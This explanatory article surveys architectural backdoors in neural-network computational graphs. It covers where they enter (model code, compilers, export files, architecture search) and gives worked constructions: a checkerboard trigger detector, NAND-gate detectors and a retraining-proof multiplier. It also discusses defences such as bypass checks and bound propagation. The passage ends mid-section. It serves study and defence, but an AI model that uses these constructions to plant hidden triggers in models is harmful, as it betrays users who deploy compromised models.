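# Architectural backdoors in neural network computational graphs: where they are inserted and how the insertion points differ

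## How a model is built, and where a backdoor can enter

A neural network consists of a fixed arrangement of operations and a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. An architectural backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into the operations. A secret pattern in the input makes the network give the output the attacker wants, or simply a wrong one. A well-made architectural backdoor works whatever weights the network has learned. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) coined the term. Most earlier work on backdoors, including most defences, concerned training data and weights. Researchers have since found ways to insert architectural backdoors through architecture-search software, compilers and exported model files.

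### The computational graph

A computational graph writes a network as nodes, each of them an operation, joined by edges that carry data from one operation to the next. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, give the standard formula for one layer:

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The layer multiplies the previous layer's output $a_{i-1}$ by the weights $w_i$, adds the biases $b_i$ (also learned, and counted among the weights from here on), and applies a fixed function $\phi$ to the result. A two-layer classifier that takes two numbers as input and outputs one of two classes needs six nodes. The last column of the table shows the values as the input (1, 2) passes through the graph, with arbitrarily chosen weights: $W_1$ has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), $b_1$ is (0, −1), $W_2$ has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 0), and $b_2$ is (0, 1).

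| Node | Operation | Learned numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input | none | (1, 2) |
| 2 | Linear layer: multiply by $W_1$, add $b_1$ | 6 | (−1, 1) |
| 3 | ReLU: replace negative values with 0 | none | (0, 1) |
| 4 | Linear layer: multiply by $W_2$, add $b_2$ | 6 | (2, 1) |
| 5 | Softmax: turn scores into probabilities | none | (0.73, 0.27) |
| 6 | Argmax: pick the more probable class | none | class 1 |

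Training can change only the twelve numbers in nodes 2 and 4. The model definition, which is ordinary source code, fixes everything else: the number of layers, the ReLU between them, and the lack of a direct edge from the input to the output.

Suppose someone adds two nodes. One is a trigger detector, which reads the input directly and outputs 1 if a chosen pattern is present and 0 otherwise. The other multiplies that output by 100 and adds the result to the score for class 2, just before the softmax. Without the pattern, the detector outputs 0 and the classifier gives the same result as before. With the pattern, the classifier picks class 2 unless the learned weights already put class 1 ahead by 100 or more. Neither added node has learned parameters, so training can't change them.

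### From source code to a running model

Few developers write a model definition from scratch. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer usually picks an architecture from a benchmark leaderboard or a recent paper, then looks for an implementation online. The code may come from a model hub or a stranger's repository, and it sometimes comes with pretrained weights. Implementations of the same architecture differ. For example, the version of ResNet18, a common image classifier, on PyTorch's hub differs from both the original paper's description and a popular community version. Developers expect such discrepancies and seldom check them, which makes it easier for an attacker to add one deliberately.

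Some definitions come from architecture search, in which software tries many structures and keeps those that perform well on a task. The search program and its building blocks may come from third parties. The resulting networks are often hard for a person to read, and there is no simple published design to compare them with. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that even randomly wired networks have reached competitive accuracy, so an odd-looking connection is weak evidence of tampering.

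Training then sets the weights. Many users train the network themselves on their own data. Others hire a cloud service or fine-tune someone else's weights, because training a large network from scratch can take weeks on many processors. Gu and colleagues model an outsourced arrangement in which the user specifies the architecture, receives trained weights, and accepts them if accuracy on held-out data reaches an agreed level. Held-out data normally contains no triggers, so a backdoored model can pass this test.

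A compiler turns the trained network into code for a particular processor, usually working through several intermediate representations of the graph in succession. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a high-level form that describes the whole graph, an operator-level form that makes parallel execution and memory allocation explicit, and a low-level form specific to the hardware, such as CUDA for graphics processors. Some systems compile the entire model into one binary ahead of time. Others interpret the graph while the model runs and call optimised routines for each operation.

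Users rarely write any of this software. They install a compiler such as TVM, use the one that came with their device, or pay a company to compile and deploy the model. Outsiders can also propose new code to an established compiler, such as support for a new chip. Clifford and colleagues judge that an attack through an unaudited compiler binary would probably work on most users, because compilers are very complex and proprietary ones are difficult to audit. They did not survey anyone to check this, but the supply chain has failed before. In December 2022, a malicious dependency got into the nightly builds of PyTorch, a leading machine-learning framework.

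Export saves the graph and its weights in a portable file. The best-known format is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which lets a model trained in one framework run in another. Export and compilation do not always come in the same order. A developer may export a graph first and leave compilation to the target machine. The terms are also used loosely; Langford and colleagues speak of compiling a model "into" ONNX. Before deployment, the file may also pass through a public repository, where someone else can alter and repost it. At deployment, a company loads the model on its servers or ships it inside an application, in which case the end user receives a model that is already at least partly compiled.

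The order of these steps matters for defence. A developer who reads the source code cannot find a node that a compiler adds later, and one who inspects a clean exported file cannot tell whether the binary that a later tool makes from it is also clean. *ImpNet* therefore marks on its map of the pipeline where a defender could look for a backdoor, as well as where an attacker could insert one.

### Poisoned data, altered weights, altered structure

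Langford and colleagues define a backdoor as hidden, unauthorised functionality in a network that an attacker can activate with a trigger, which is a modification to the original input. This definition leaves open where in the network the functionality resides. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) had earlier defined a backdoor as a hidden pattern "trained into" a network, wording that would exclude an architectural backdoor. The paper also usefully distinguishes backdoors from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model that has not been tampered with. In its account, an adversarial alteration is made for one particular image, whereas a backdoor trigger works on arbitrary images once the network has been tampered with.

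*BadNets* is the early demonstration that most later papers use as a comparison. Gu and colleagues copied some of the training images for a small handwritten-digit classifier, added a bright pixel to the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies false labels, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. They repeated this for all 90 pairs of true and false digit labels. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while at least 99.9% of the images with the bright pixel received the attacker's label. In a second experiment, a traffic-sign detector classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when a small sticker-like image appeared on them. The researchers also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and the detector made the same mistake with 95% confidence.

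Gu and colleagues first consider a separate network that would recognise the trigger, with a final layer to merge its result into the output. They set the idea aside because in their scenario the user specifies the architecture and the attacker may not change it. Poisoning the training data avoided that restriction by making the user's own network learn to detect the trigger. When the researchers plotted the digit network's first layer, they found filters that appeared to serve only to recognise the trigger. The traffic-sign network had groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present.

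Later authors disagree about how to classify the attack. Langford and colleagues call it parameter-based, meaning that the backdoor resides in the weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey from the Alan Turing Institute (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), lists it under data poisoning. Both are defensible, since the attacker alters the data and the behaviour ends up in the weights. An attacker can also edit the weights of a trained model directly, as in the "handcrafted" backdoors of Hong, Carlini and Kurakin. The categories are better read as describing what the attacker changes, because poisoning the data and editing the weights both leave the backdoor in the weights.

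Discarding the weights removes both because they share that location. If the user resets every weight to a random value and trains again on clean data, the learned detector is gone and nothing in the new data would teach the network another one. Keeping some of the weights can keep the backdoor. Gu and colleagues adapted their backdoored American traffic-sign network to Swedish signs by retraining only the final, fully connected layers, which left the convolutional layers and their trigger neurons unchanged. Accuracy on Swedish signs was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it. In a network adapted the same way from an original without a backdoor, the trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points.

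Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive a complete reset of a model's weights. They prepared three image classifiers, one with a BadNets backdoor, one with a handcrafted backdoor and one with their own architectural backdoor, and confirmed that each attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. They then reinitialised all the weights and trained the networks on a different dataset, of celebrity faces. After retraining, the trigger affected the BadNets and handcrafted models no more than it affected a model that had never had a backdoor, but it still reduced the accuracy of the model with the architectural backdoor to chance.

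In the small classifier above, the reset replaces the twelve numbers in nodes 2 and 4 and leaves the two added nodes in place. The reset removes a backdoor learned from poisoned data only if the new training data is clean; a user who retrains on the same poisoned images will probably get the backdoor back. A backdoor built into the structure can fail after retraining, because the learned layers may adjust to cancel the detector's effect if it fires by accident during training. Bober-Irizar and colleagues had this problem with some of their own designs.

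### Four routes into the graph

Childress and colleagues sort architectural backdoors into four families by how the attacker inserts them. In the first, the design-time family, someone who writes or edits the model definition adds the extra structure. In the second, compromised build tools add or change operations during compilation or export. In the third, the attacker tampers with architecture search, for example by changing the score that the search maximises or by planting a bad component among its building blocks. The fourth family, hybrids, combines these routes or combines an altered structure with poisoned data.

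What an attacker needs differs greatly between these families. Publishing a model definition under a plausible name takes little more than an account on a code-hosting site, although somebody still has to use the definition. Getting malicious code into a widely used compiler is much harder, but it could affect every model the compiler processes. Compilers are grouped with export tools, yet an attacker can edit an exported file with access to that file alone, without controlling any tool. The hybrid family has the least evidence behind it. Childress and colleagues mostly describe what an attacker could do, and for two of the family's three entries, the work they cite (*ImpNet* for one, Bober-Irizar and colleagues for the other) describes an attack at a single stage.

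The survey divides each family into three, making twelve categories, and presents the list as adapted from Langford and colleagues (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025), who also have twelve. The two lists are alike mostly in length. Langford and colleagues sort backdoors by how they work: how the backdoor detects the trigger, how the signal travels through the network, and whether the attack is targeted. The survey sorts mainly by the route by which a backdoor enters the model, though its design-time entries do describe mechanisms. The same pair of extra nodes could come from a model's author, a compiler or an export tool, so it would fall under three different headings in the survey but remain a single type for Langford and colleagues.

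The lists can also differ on a particular attack. Küchler and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, describe a backdoor that passes data between users whose requests the model processes together. They say their insertion method fits none of Langford and colleagues' categories. The survey classifies the attack under design-time structures, as a trigger distributed over several parts of the graph.

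### The standard defences

Experiments on architectural backdoors often use the same three defences, usually to test whether an attack can survive them. Their designers meant them for backdoors stored in a model's weights.

Neural Cleanse uses trigger inversion. For each class, it searches for the smallest change to the input that makes the model assign images from every other class to that class. If one class needs a far smaller change than the rest, Wang and colleagues take that class to be the attacker's target and the change to be an approximate copy of the trigger.

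STRIP filters inputs while the model is in use. It blends each incoming image with several clean ones and compares the model's predictions for the blends. Predictions for an image without a trigger should vary, so predictions that hardly change suggest that a trigger is determining the output.

Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay mostly inactive on clean data, because some of them may serve only the backdoor, and then trains the remaining network a little further to recover lost accuracy. It can greatly reduce a model's performance even when used against the kind of backdoor it was meant for. When Wang and colleagues applied it to one of their traffic-sign models, performance dropped rapidly.

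## A checkerboard detector hidden in a pooling layer

Bober-Irizar and colleagues built their backdoor by hand from one extra connection and one altered layer. They released the work as a preprint in 2022 and presented it at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, in 2023. They assume a fairly weak attacker, who can write the model definition using standard components but can't run code on the user's machine. Once the user has the model, the attacker can't change its weights or choose which parameters training may adjust.

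### Where the extra connection goes

The paper explains the design using AlexNet, an older image classifier, scaled down for 32×32-pixel images. AlexNet starts with convolutional layers, which turn the image into a stack of feature maps, and ends with fully connected layers, which turn those maps into a score for each class. An average-pooling layer between them, which has no weights, shrinks each feature map to a 6×6 grid by averaging neighbouring values. The attacker replaces this layer with a version that receives the original image as well as the feature maps. The new layer pools the maps as before, runs a trigger detector on the image, and adds the detector's output to the pooled maps.

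The detector has to read the image itself because the attacker can't know what the feature maps will contain. Convolutional filters start from random values, so their order can change even when someone trains the same network twice on the same data. A detector connected to the tenth feature map might receive vertical edges after one training run and patches of green after the next. The input pixels don't depend on the weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that designs consistently failed when the detector did not operate directly on the image.

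The detector should add almost nothing on clean images. False alarms lower clean accuracy, which makes the backdoor easier to notice, and they can also lead training to cancel the detector. The weights of the fully connected layers after it can adjust until they compute a copy of its signal and subtract it. If the detector stays at zero throughout training, it has no effect on the error, so the weights don't learn to cancel it.

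### From a white square to a checkerboard

The first version detects a 3×3 block of white pixels. Pixel values run from −1 for black to 1 for white, and the detector computes $(e^{x} - 1)^{10}$ for each pixel. That gives about 224 for white, 0.01 for black and 0 for mid-grey. The detector then takes the minimum over each 3×3 window, so a lone white pixel does not trigger it. But any white area of that size does, anywhere in the picture, and many ordinary photographs contain one.

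The improved version requires white and black pixels in the same window:

$$A = \mathrm{avgpool}\big((e^{\beta x} - \delta)^{\alpha}\big)\cdot \mathrm{avgpool}\big((e^{-\beta x} - \delta)^{\alpha}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a pixel value, avgpool averages over a 3×3 window, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ are constants that the attacker sets. White pixels make the first average large, and black pixels make the second large. The formula multiplies the two averages, so $A$ is large only if the window contains both white and black pixels. The formula has to use an average instead of the minimum because no window can be entirely white and entirely black at once.

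The table shows the formula's output for several windows, using $\beta = \delta = 1$ and $\alpha = 10$, the values the paper gives for the white-square version.

| 3×3 window | First average | Second average | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mid-grey | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All white | 224.4 | 0.0102 | 2.3 |
| Checkerboard, five white and four black | 124.6 | 99.7 | about 12,400 |
| The same checkerboard at half contrast (0.5 and −0.5) | 0.0074 | 0.0059 | 0.00004 |
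| Straight edge, six white and three black | 149.6 | 74.8 | about 11,200 |

The published formula puts the exponent $\alpha$ after the pooling bracket, which could mean that the layer averages first and then raises the result to the power. But then the detector would fail to detect its trigger, because the checkerboard would score about 0.000003 while a plain white window would still score 2.3. The power must therefore apply to each pixel before averaging, as it does in the white-square version.

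The last row shows a weakness of the formula, which responds to near-pure black and white close together in any arrangement because averages ignore position. A sharp black edge on a white background scores about 90% as much as the trigger. Such edges are probably uncommon in photographs shrunk to 32×32 pixels, but black lettering on a white sign could come close. Even a plain white window scores 2.3, which is small only by comparison. Langford and colleagues call the resulting background signal "average leakage" and note that a network trained with the detector in place learns to allow for it.

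The altered layer shrinks $A$ to the 6×6 grid by keeping the largest value in each part of the image, then adds those values to the pooled feature maps. Values in the thousands are far larger than anything the convolutional layers have computed, so the fully connected layers receive much the same input for every triggered image and tend to predict the same class. That class depends on the weights, so the attacker can't choose it in advance.

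### The handcrafted baseline

The experiments compare this backdoor with BadNets, the data-poisoning attack, and with a backdoor that an attacker edits into the weights by hand. The editing method comes from *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021). The attacker starts with a trained network and looks for neurons and filters that can be switched off with little loss of accuracy. In the first convolutional layer, the attacker typically overwrites one to three filters with copies of the trigger pattern, so that these filters respond strongly to it. In the later layers, the attacker increases selected weights until the chosen neurons' responses to clean and triggered images hardly overlap, then connects those neurons to the score of the target class. An optional "guard bias" holds the neurons near zero on clean images, so that fine-tuning on clean data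 has little effect on the edited weights.

All of this takes minutes on a standard network and doesn't require the original training data. In their own tests, Hong and colleagues reported attack success rates of at least 96% and clean accuracy losses of about 3% or less.

### Direct use, fine-tuning and retraining

Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested all three attacks in cases where the user runs the attacker's model as it is, fine-tunes it on new data, or keeps only the architecture and trains it from scratch. They used VGG-11, another standard image classifier, with a 3×3 checkerboard in the bottom left corner of the image as the trigger. They mainly measured triggered accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model still classifies correctly. For an untargeted attack on ten equally common classes, a triggered accuracy of about 10% means the model does no better than random guessing.

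For direct use, the researchers worked with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each attack, they trained a model 50 times, discarded runs with clean accuracy below 75%, and kept the run with the highest ratio of clean to triggered accuracy.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% | 1.05 |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% | 8.06 |
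| Handcrafted | 77.0% | 19.6% | 3.93 |
| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% | 8.02 |

These are best cases. That is a fair way to model an attacker who can train many models and publish one, but the figures don't show how often a single attempt works. The architectural backdoor does about as well as BadNets and costs 1.2 points of clean accuracy. A user who doesn't retrain the model therefore gives the attacker little reason to prefer it. (Langford and colleagues print the same four rows of figures but name the network as AlexNet.)

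To test fine-tuning, Bober-Irizar and colleagues trained the backdoored models on 19,829 images of German traffic signs in ten classes, then fine-tuned them on a Belgian dataset of 3,158 images. The BadNets backdoor faded slowly over 20 passes through the data, and the handcrafted one disappeared after the first pass. The architectural backdoor remained throughout. Its triggered accuracy occasionally jumped up or down because the model gave all triggered images the same class, that class changed as the weights changed, and some classes contain more of the test images than others. The plot of these results shows one run per attack.

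The handcrafted backdoor did much worse here than in Hong and colleagues' tests, where five passes of fine-tuning reduced attack success by only about 11%, a little less than for backdoors from poisoned data. However, they fine-tuned on more images from the same task, whereas the Belgian signs were a new dataset with partly different classes. The comparison may also have used a weaker copy of the attack. On CIFAR-10, the original attack lowered clean accuracy by one point with a different network, while the copy lowered it by more than four. The fine-tuning test is therefore poor evidence that handcrafted backdoors are fragile in general.

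Retraining from scratch gives a much clearer result, and Hong and colleagues accept that enough retraining will always remove their backdoor. In the celebrity-face test, the attacker's models were first trained on CIFAR-10, then retrained on images of twelve people from the IMDB-Wiki dataset. Only the architectural backdoor survived, and in the published examples the retrained model labelled every triggered face as Will Smith. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also retrained on CIFAR-10 and on the German traffic signs, with 50 runs for each attack, and the architectural backdoor survived on all three datasets.

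The published paper gives the drop in accuracy on the faces as eightfold in one place and tenfold in another. It also says that all three attacks had a "triggered accuracy" above 90% before retraining, which by its own definition would mean that they had failed. The preprint has "backdoor success rate" in that sentence, which must be what the researchers meant.

### Three requirements and the checks they suggest

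Bober-Irizar and colleagues concluded from these experiments, and from the designs that failed, that a working architectural backdoor must meet three requirements. Each one gives a defender something to look for.

The backdoor needs a path from the input to the output that training can't block. The 2022 preprint rules out any learnable parameters on this path that could cancel the trigger. The CVPR version has to relax this rule because the signal in the researchers' design passes through the fully connected layers, which have weights. A backdoor can tolerate learned layers after the detector if the detector seldom fires during training.

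The corresponding defence is to reject any architecture that connects its input to its output in this way. Checking only for a direct edge to the output layer would miss the checkerboard design, whose extra connection stops at the pooling layer. It is safer to check for any route by which the raw image reaches a late layer without passing through the learned layers before it. Childress and colleagues also list input-to-output bypasses among the typical signs of an architectural backdoor, along with extra gating layers and operations that do not appear in the source code. They note that skip connections, which carry data past one or more layers, are normal and harmless in networks such as ResNet. But the skip connections in a standard ResNet start after the first convolutional layer, so they carry learned features. A connection that carries raw pixels deep into an image classifier is much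 more unusual.

The detector must be weight-agnostic. The checkerboard detector meets this requirement because it consists of exponentials, averages and a multiplication, with constants that training doesn't change. Bober-Irizar and colleagues mention that logic gates would also work, an idea that Langford and colleagues later developed into detectors for arbitrary triggers.

A component without weights has the same range of possible outputs before and after training, while a learned layer's range changes with its weights. The researchers therefore suggest using interval bound propagation to search for components whose range stays fixed. This method takes the lowest and highest value of each input and calculates bounds on the result of each operation in turn. For pixels between −1 and 1, each average in the checkerboard formula lies between 0 and 224.4, so the method bounds $A$ between 0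 and about 50,300, both before and after retraining.

The true maximum of $A$ is only about 12,400. The bound is higher because the method treats the two averages as independent, although a window can't be all white and all black at once. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found that such bounds can be quite weak for general networks, and they got tight ones by training networks specifically for this. A loose bound is still enough here, because the defender only needs to see that it stays constant. A harder problem is that harmless components have constant bounds too. A softmax, for example, always outputs values between 0 and 1. The method can list parts to examine, but a person still has to decide what each part is for. Bober-Irizar and colleagues propose this check but don't report testing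 it.

A targeted attack also needs asymmetric parts. A standard output layer treats all classes alike until training sets its weights, so a signal that enters before that layer can't single out a class chosen in advance. The preprint concluded that targeted attacks were impossible with this backdoor, but for the CVPR version the researchers built one by adding the detector's signal to a single output neuron. After retraining from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attack produced the chosen class 100% of the time, whichever class they picked. They kept the untargeted design for their main experiments because someone reading the architecture would easily notice an output layer that handles one class differently.

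### Limits of the design

The checkerboard detector recognises only one kind of pattern, and the paper gives no method for building detectors for other kinds. The researchers tried using architecture search to find backdoored structures automatically, but the results were weak and disappeared within a few epochs of fine-tuning.

Langford and colleagues list further faults. The backdoor activates only some of the time, and it must be present before training begins. Adding it to a trained model lowers accuracy because the weights were learned without the leakage. Langford and colleagues also say the design relies on operations that ONNX does not support, although their own diagram of it comes from an ONNX file.

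The visible patch is another weak point. Bober-Irizar and colleagues expected the existing defences SentiNet and Februus to defeat the attack, because both look for small regions of an image that have too much influence on the prediction. They also pointed out that an attacker doesn't have to use a patch.

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *A Backdoor Attack Scheme with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*, later built a version with an invisible trigger. They ran a similar connection from the image to the output of the average-pooling layer in a ResNet-18, but their trigger covers the whole picture and changes each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255. After scaling and rounding, nearly all the pixel values are even, and the detector counts the even ones. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81% with clean images. It fell to 73% when the researchers added the trigger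 to all test images of one class, and to 41% when they added it to five classes. Each class makes up a tenth of the test set, so a loss of about eight points per class means the model misclassified nearly all the triggered images. Because the trigger depends on exact pixel values, it would probably not survive JPEG compression or resizing. Although a person can't see the trigger, the connection from the image to the pooling layer is still in the graph, where a check for bypasses could find it.

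## A detector for any trigger, built from logic gates

Langford and colleagues removed the checkerboard design's restriction to one kind of pattern by building the detector from logic gates, which can test for any pattern. They built the gates from ordinary arithmetic with no trainable parameters.

The attacker has the same limited access as in Bober-Irizar and colleagues' work. The user trains the network and looks through the code for obvious tricks, such as an if statement that checks for one particular input. In the paper's example, a camera on a private road reads number plates. A driver who often uses the road uploads a backdoored model to a public library, and the road's operator downloads it and fine-tunes it. The system then misreads any plate with a certain sticker beside it.

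### From one gate to any condition

A logic gate takes inputs of 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1. The NAND gate (short for "not and") returns 0 only if both of its inputs are 1. Langford and colleagues write it using addition, subtraction and the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, 0 for zero and −1 for a negative number:

$$\mathrm{NAND}(a, b) = \mathrm{sign}\big((1 - a) + (1 - b)\big)$$

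| a | b | (1 − a) + (1 − b) | NAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All other gates can be built from NAND. Feeding the same bit into both inputs of a NAND gate gives NOT. Reversing the output of NAND gives AND, and reversing both of its inputs gives OR. Together, these gates can detect any condition on a fixed number of bits. The detector has one test for each combination of bits that should set it off. Each test is built from AND and NOT so that only its combination passes, and OR joins the tests. A trigger made of nine black or white pixels in a fixed place needs only one test, on nine bits.

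The paper demonstrates this with a two-layer classifier and a trigger of four bits. (The caption gives the trigger as 1110, but the code printed above it responds to 1000.)

The truth table holds only when each input is exactly 0 or 1. Given 0.9 and 1, the gate adds 0.1 and 0 and returns 1, as if one of the inputs had been 0. Pixels take many values in between, so a gate-based detector for photographs must first convert them to bits, for example by comparing each one with a fixed threshold.

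Once the detector fires, the backdoor must change the prediction regardless of what the learned weights have computed. In the two-layer classifier, the added code first subtracts the highest class score from all the scores, which doesn't change the softmax output. If the detector outputs 1, the code then raises the target class's score by one more than the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Suppose the scores are 2, 5 and 1 and the first class is the target. Subtracting 5 gives −3, 0 and −4. The gap is 4, so the target's score rises by 5, from −3 to 2, and becomes the highest. After the subtraction, the target's score is never lower than minus the gap, so the increase always brings it to 1 or more, while the others stay at 0 or less. Unlike the fixed bonus of 100 in the earlier six-node example, this increase works however far ahead another class is.

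A developer who prints a summary of this classifier sees two linear layers and a dropout layer, as in the clean version. PyTorch's summary lists only the parts that the programmer registered as layers, and the gates are plain arithmetic in the function that passes data through those layers. The developer has to read that function or look at the full computational graph to find the gates.

### The twelve types

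Langford and colleagues define twelve types of backdoor by combining two ways of detecting the trigger (constants or operators), three paths for the signal (separate, shared or interleaved) and two goals (targeted or untargeted).

A constant-based detector stores a copy of the trigger in the graph and compares it with the relevant part of the input. This is simple to write, but it leaves an unexplained array of numbers that a reviewer could find. An operator-based detector stores no constants and may compute the numbers it needs as it runs. For instance, it can subtract the input from itself to get 0, then add two sigmoids of 0 to get 1.

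A detector may also use pooling. One published detector looks at 2×2 windows of pixels, with −1 for black and 1 for white. It takes the higher value in each column and keeps the lower of the two. It then takes the lower value in each row and keeps the higher of the two. The detector's output is the product of the two kept values. Of the sixteen possible black-and-white windows, the two checkerboards give −1 and the other fourteen give 1. Unlike Bober-Irizar and colleagues' formula, this detector therefore never responds to a sharp edge as if it were the trigger.

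The choice of path has the largest effect on how hard the backdoor is to build and hide. A separate path runs from the detector straight to a late layer, as in the checkerboard design. It takes few lines of code, and the rest of the network can't distort the signal. However, the extra branch may be visible in a drawing of the graph.

A shared path sends the signal through the network's own layers. This is easy if the attacker only wants wrong answers, because the backdoor can destroy the input whenever the trigger is present. Forcing a chosen class is much harder. The attacker doesn't know the layers' weights, so the backdoor must in effect supply data that looks like the target class. An attacker who uses constants can store such data, but one who uses only operators has to compute it, and the amount of code grows with the complexity of the dataset.

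An interleaved path leaves and rejoins the main flow of data several times, with a partial detector at each stage. The number of added parts grows with the network's size, and the attacker has to keep the signal from being lost each time it changes form. Langford and colleagues think interleaved paths could be very hard to detect.

They built all twelve types and trained them on CIFAR-10. The table gives the increase in running time and the number of added lines of code, with the operator-based version first and the constant-based version second.

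| Path and goal | What the backdoor does | Extra running time | Extra lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, targeted | Changes the output scores | 6.0% / 4.6% | 7 / 8 |
| Separate, untargeted | Corrupts data in a later layer | 5.4% / 4.3% | 6 / 9 |
| Shared, targeted | Replaces data with something that resembles the target class | 11,380% / 4.5% | 100+ / 100+ |
| Shared, untargeted | Destroys the input | 3.5% / 4.4% | 6 / 8 |
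| Interleaved, targeted | Spreads detection over several layers | 7.7% / 6.2% | 20 / 16 |
| Interleaved, untargeted | Spreads detection over several layers | 8.0% / 6.4% | 22 / 15 |

All twelve reached an attack success rate of 100% with no loss of clean accuracy. One makes the network about 115 times slower, which any user would notice. The other eleven increase running time by at most 8%, and a user without a clean copy of the network has nothing to compare it with. The paper gives the medians as 5.4% and nine lines, but the twelve figures give 5.7% and 12 lines, which doesn't affect the argument.

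The researchers trained each network with and without its backdoor, using the same random seed and switching off every source of randomness in the software, and the two sets of weights were identical to the last bit. A perfect detector outputs 0 on every clean training image, so training proceeds as if the backdoor were absent. No defence that examines only the weights can therefore detect the backdoor.

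They also repeated Bober-Irizar and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, adding their own operator-based, shared-path, untargeted backdoor. Its clean accuracy was 81.4%, the same as for a model without a backdoor and 1.2 points higher than for the checkerboard design. Triggered accuracy was 10.0% for both backdoors, the level of random guessing. Since some answers were still correct, the 100% success rate for untargeted types must mean that the trigger always took effect, not that every answer was wrong.

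All of these experiments used a checkerboard trigger, to allow comparison with the earlier work. The logic of the gates is sound and implies that the method extends to arbitrary triggers, but the experiments didn't measure how well other patterns work on real images. They also used only CIFAR-10. In their survey, Childress and colleagues credit the paper with a 96.2% attack success rate after full retraining on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. The 2024 preprint contains neither that figure nor any ImageNet experiment, and in a later section of the survey they link the retraining results to CIFAR-10.

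### Why retraining can't remove it

Bober-Irizar and colleagues had to hope that the learned layers would not adjust to cancel their detector's signal. Langford and colleagues describe a construction for which no hope is needed. Let $d(x)$ be the output of a detector without weights, and let $v$ be the value that it gives for every input containing the trigger. The attacker first sharpens the detector:

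$$d^*(x) = \big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(d(x) - v)\big)^{\alpha} \cdot \big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(v - d(x))\big)^{\alpha}$$

The attacker then multiplies the network's output $f(x)$ by a factor that depends on the result:

$$f^*(x) = f(x) \cdot \big(1 - d^*(x)\big)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, so at least one of the two brackets in the first formula equals 1. The other is 1 minus the distance between $d$ and $v$. If the trigger is present, the distance is 0, $d^*$ is 1, and $f^*$ is 0 for every class. If the distance is larger, but not too large, the other bracket is a fraction, and raising it to the power $\alpha$ brings it close to 0. The network's output then passes through almost unchanged.

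The example in the table uses the pooling detector with its sign reversed and $\alpha = 10$. Here $d$ is the highest value the reversed detector gives anywhere in the image, so a perfect checkerboard gives $v = 1$ and no image can score below −1.

| Input | d | Distance from v | d* | f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image with the trigger | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 for every class |
| Photograph with little contrast between neighbouring pixels | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0000001 | f, almost exactly |
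| Image with a slightly faded trigger (pixels at 0.98 and −0.98) | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.33 f |
| Blank white image | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 for every class |

The first row holds for any weights, because 0 times anything is 0. Retraining from scratch only replaces $f$ with another function, which the backdoor also multiplies by 0. Adversarial unlearning, one of the repair methods that Childress and colleagues describe, trains a model on its own trigger with the correct labels. This doesn't help either, because the output for a triggered image doesn't depend on the weights, so the gradient that training uses to adjust them is also 0 for that image.

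The other rows test the assumptions by Langford and colleagues that $\alpha$ is large enough and that $d$ seldom equals $v$ on clean inputs. The blank white image shows that these conditions aren't sufficient. At a distance of exactly 2, the bracket is −1, and an even power turns it into 1, so the backdoor fires by mistake. Beyond 2, the power makes the bracket grow. At a distance of 3, $d^*$ is 1,024 and $f^*$ is −1,023 times $f$, which reverses the order of the classes, so the model predicts the least likely one.

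So $d$ must stay within 2 of $v$ on clean images. Bober-Irizar and colleagues' checkerboard formula would break this rule, since its values run from 0 to about 12,400. Rescaling the detector solves the problem, and Langford and colleagues mention normalising a detector's output before raising it to a power.

The faded trigger shows a more practical weakness, because multiplying every score by 0.33 leaves them in the same order and the network still picks the class it would have picked anyway. The attack changes the prediction only if $d^*$ is exactly 1. That is easy to arrange for a digital image that the attacker submits directly, but much harder for a sticker beside a number plate, which the camera sees in changing light and from varying distances. A detector that first converts pixels into bits would tolerate some fading, because its gates would still output exactly 0 or 1. But the proof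 covers only changes to the weights, so it doesn't guarantee that the detector will work when the image changes.

The detector has to read something that training can't change, such as the raw input or the output of a frozen pretrained layer. If the user unfreezes that layer, the detector is no longer guaranteed to work. This form of the attack is also untargeted, because an output of zeros makes all classes tie. Forcing a particular class takes an extra step, like the one in the two-layer classifier, and that step doesn't depend on the weights either.

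### Adding the backdoor after training

A perfect detector changes nothing on clean inputs, so, unlike with the checkerboard design, weights learned without the backdoor work equally well with it.

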